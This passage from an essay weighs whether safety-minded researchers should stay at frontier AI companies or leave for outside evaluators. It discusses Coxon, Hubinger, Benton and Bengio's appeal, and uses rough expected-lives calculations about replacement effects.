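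Their jobs partly explain why they made different choices. Their estimates of the risk can't, since all three thought AI might well kill everyone. Coxon helped to make models more capable. If Anthropic replaced him with someone less skilled, its models would improve slightly more slowly, which he would presumably welcome. If it replaced Hubinger with someone less skilled, its models might be less safe. So the expectation that a replacement would do the job worse is a reason for Coxon to leave and for Hubinger to stay.

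They may also disagree about Anthropic's "Race to the Top". An employee who expects competitors to copy a careful leader has a reason to stay, while one who thinks Anthropic mainly makes competitors hurry has a reason to leave. Others may refuse to help build something that could kill everyone, even if their refusal changes nothing.

Some people leave a company but continue to work on safety. Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). At the time of writing, he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. He thought governments wouldn't find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see how fast it was advancing, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

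A rough calculation shows how someone might choose between the two kinds of job. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company puts the risk of extinction at 10% and thinks her work there lowers it by a thousandth of a percentage point, which would save 80,000 lives on average. If her replacement would achieve 90% as much, her staying saves only 8,000. Suppose she could instead work at an outside evaluator, in a post nobody else would fill, and lower the risk by a fifth as much as she does now. That would save 16,000 lives, so she should move. But if her replacement at the company would achieve only half as much as she does, her staying saves 40,000 and she should remain. Her 10% estimate doesn't affect the comparison.

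These figures are far more exact than anyone's knowledge of their own influence, so a person's stance can easily affect the decision.

Coxon told *TIME* that many colleagues felt "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would happen, so they kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control. Benton also described former colleagues who felt trapped, fearing that less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, and that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

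Critics of Yudkowsky's 2022 post feared that accepting probable failure would make people stop working. Coxon complains of almost the reverse, that acceptance kept people working on something they might otherwise have refused to do. Yudkowsky thought humanity would probably die, but he never accepted that companies should be free to build superintelligence, whereas the people Coxon describes had accepted the race to build it. However, Coxon was explaining why he had left, and those who stayed might say they were being realistic about what one employee can change.

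### Bengio's appeal to safety researchers

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asked researchers he had trained, and others who had built on his work, to reconsider working at those companies. He wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would deal with it in time. After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe this.

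Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing the race enough. He also rejected the arguments that the United States must build self-improving AI before China and that each company must build it before its rivals, because he thought none of them was ready to do so safely.

His history is a good reason for employees to examine their own motives. Someone with interesting work, a high salary and colleagues they like will find it easy to believe that staying is best for the world. But Bengio has a stake in their decision too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it and similar groups needed more time and more people. He has good reason to recruit for a project he believes in, but researchers should judge for themselves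 whether it is likely to succeed.

The effect of Bengio's appeal also depends on how many people follow it and who replaces them. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried about extinction, and 30 of them leave. If the company replaces those 30 with people who aren't worried, only ten will be left to object the next time managers want to take a risk. The appeal works much better if the company can't find good enough replacements, because it may then have to slow down.

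Worried employees can also act together without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Hubinger's reply to Coxon got attention because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, and he can speak out from inside again, which Coxon can no longer do after resigning.

Those who stay can guard against the self-deception Bengio described by deciding in advance what would make them leave. Amodei called for slower AI development in the same month Coxon resigned. An employee who stays because they expect Anthropic to slow down can write down what they expect it to do and by what date, show the note to a friend outside the company, and resign if Anthropic hasn't done it by then.
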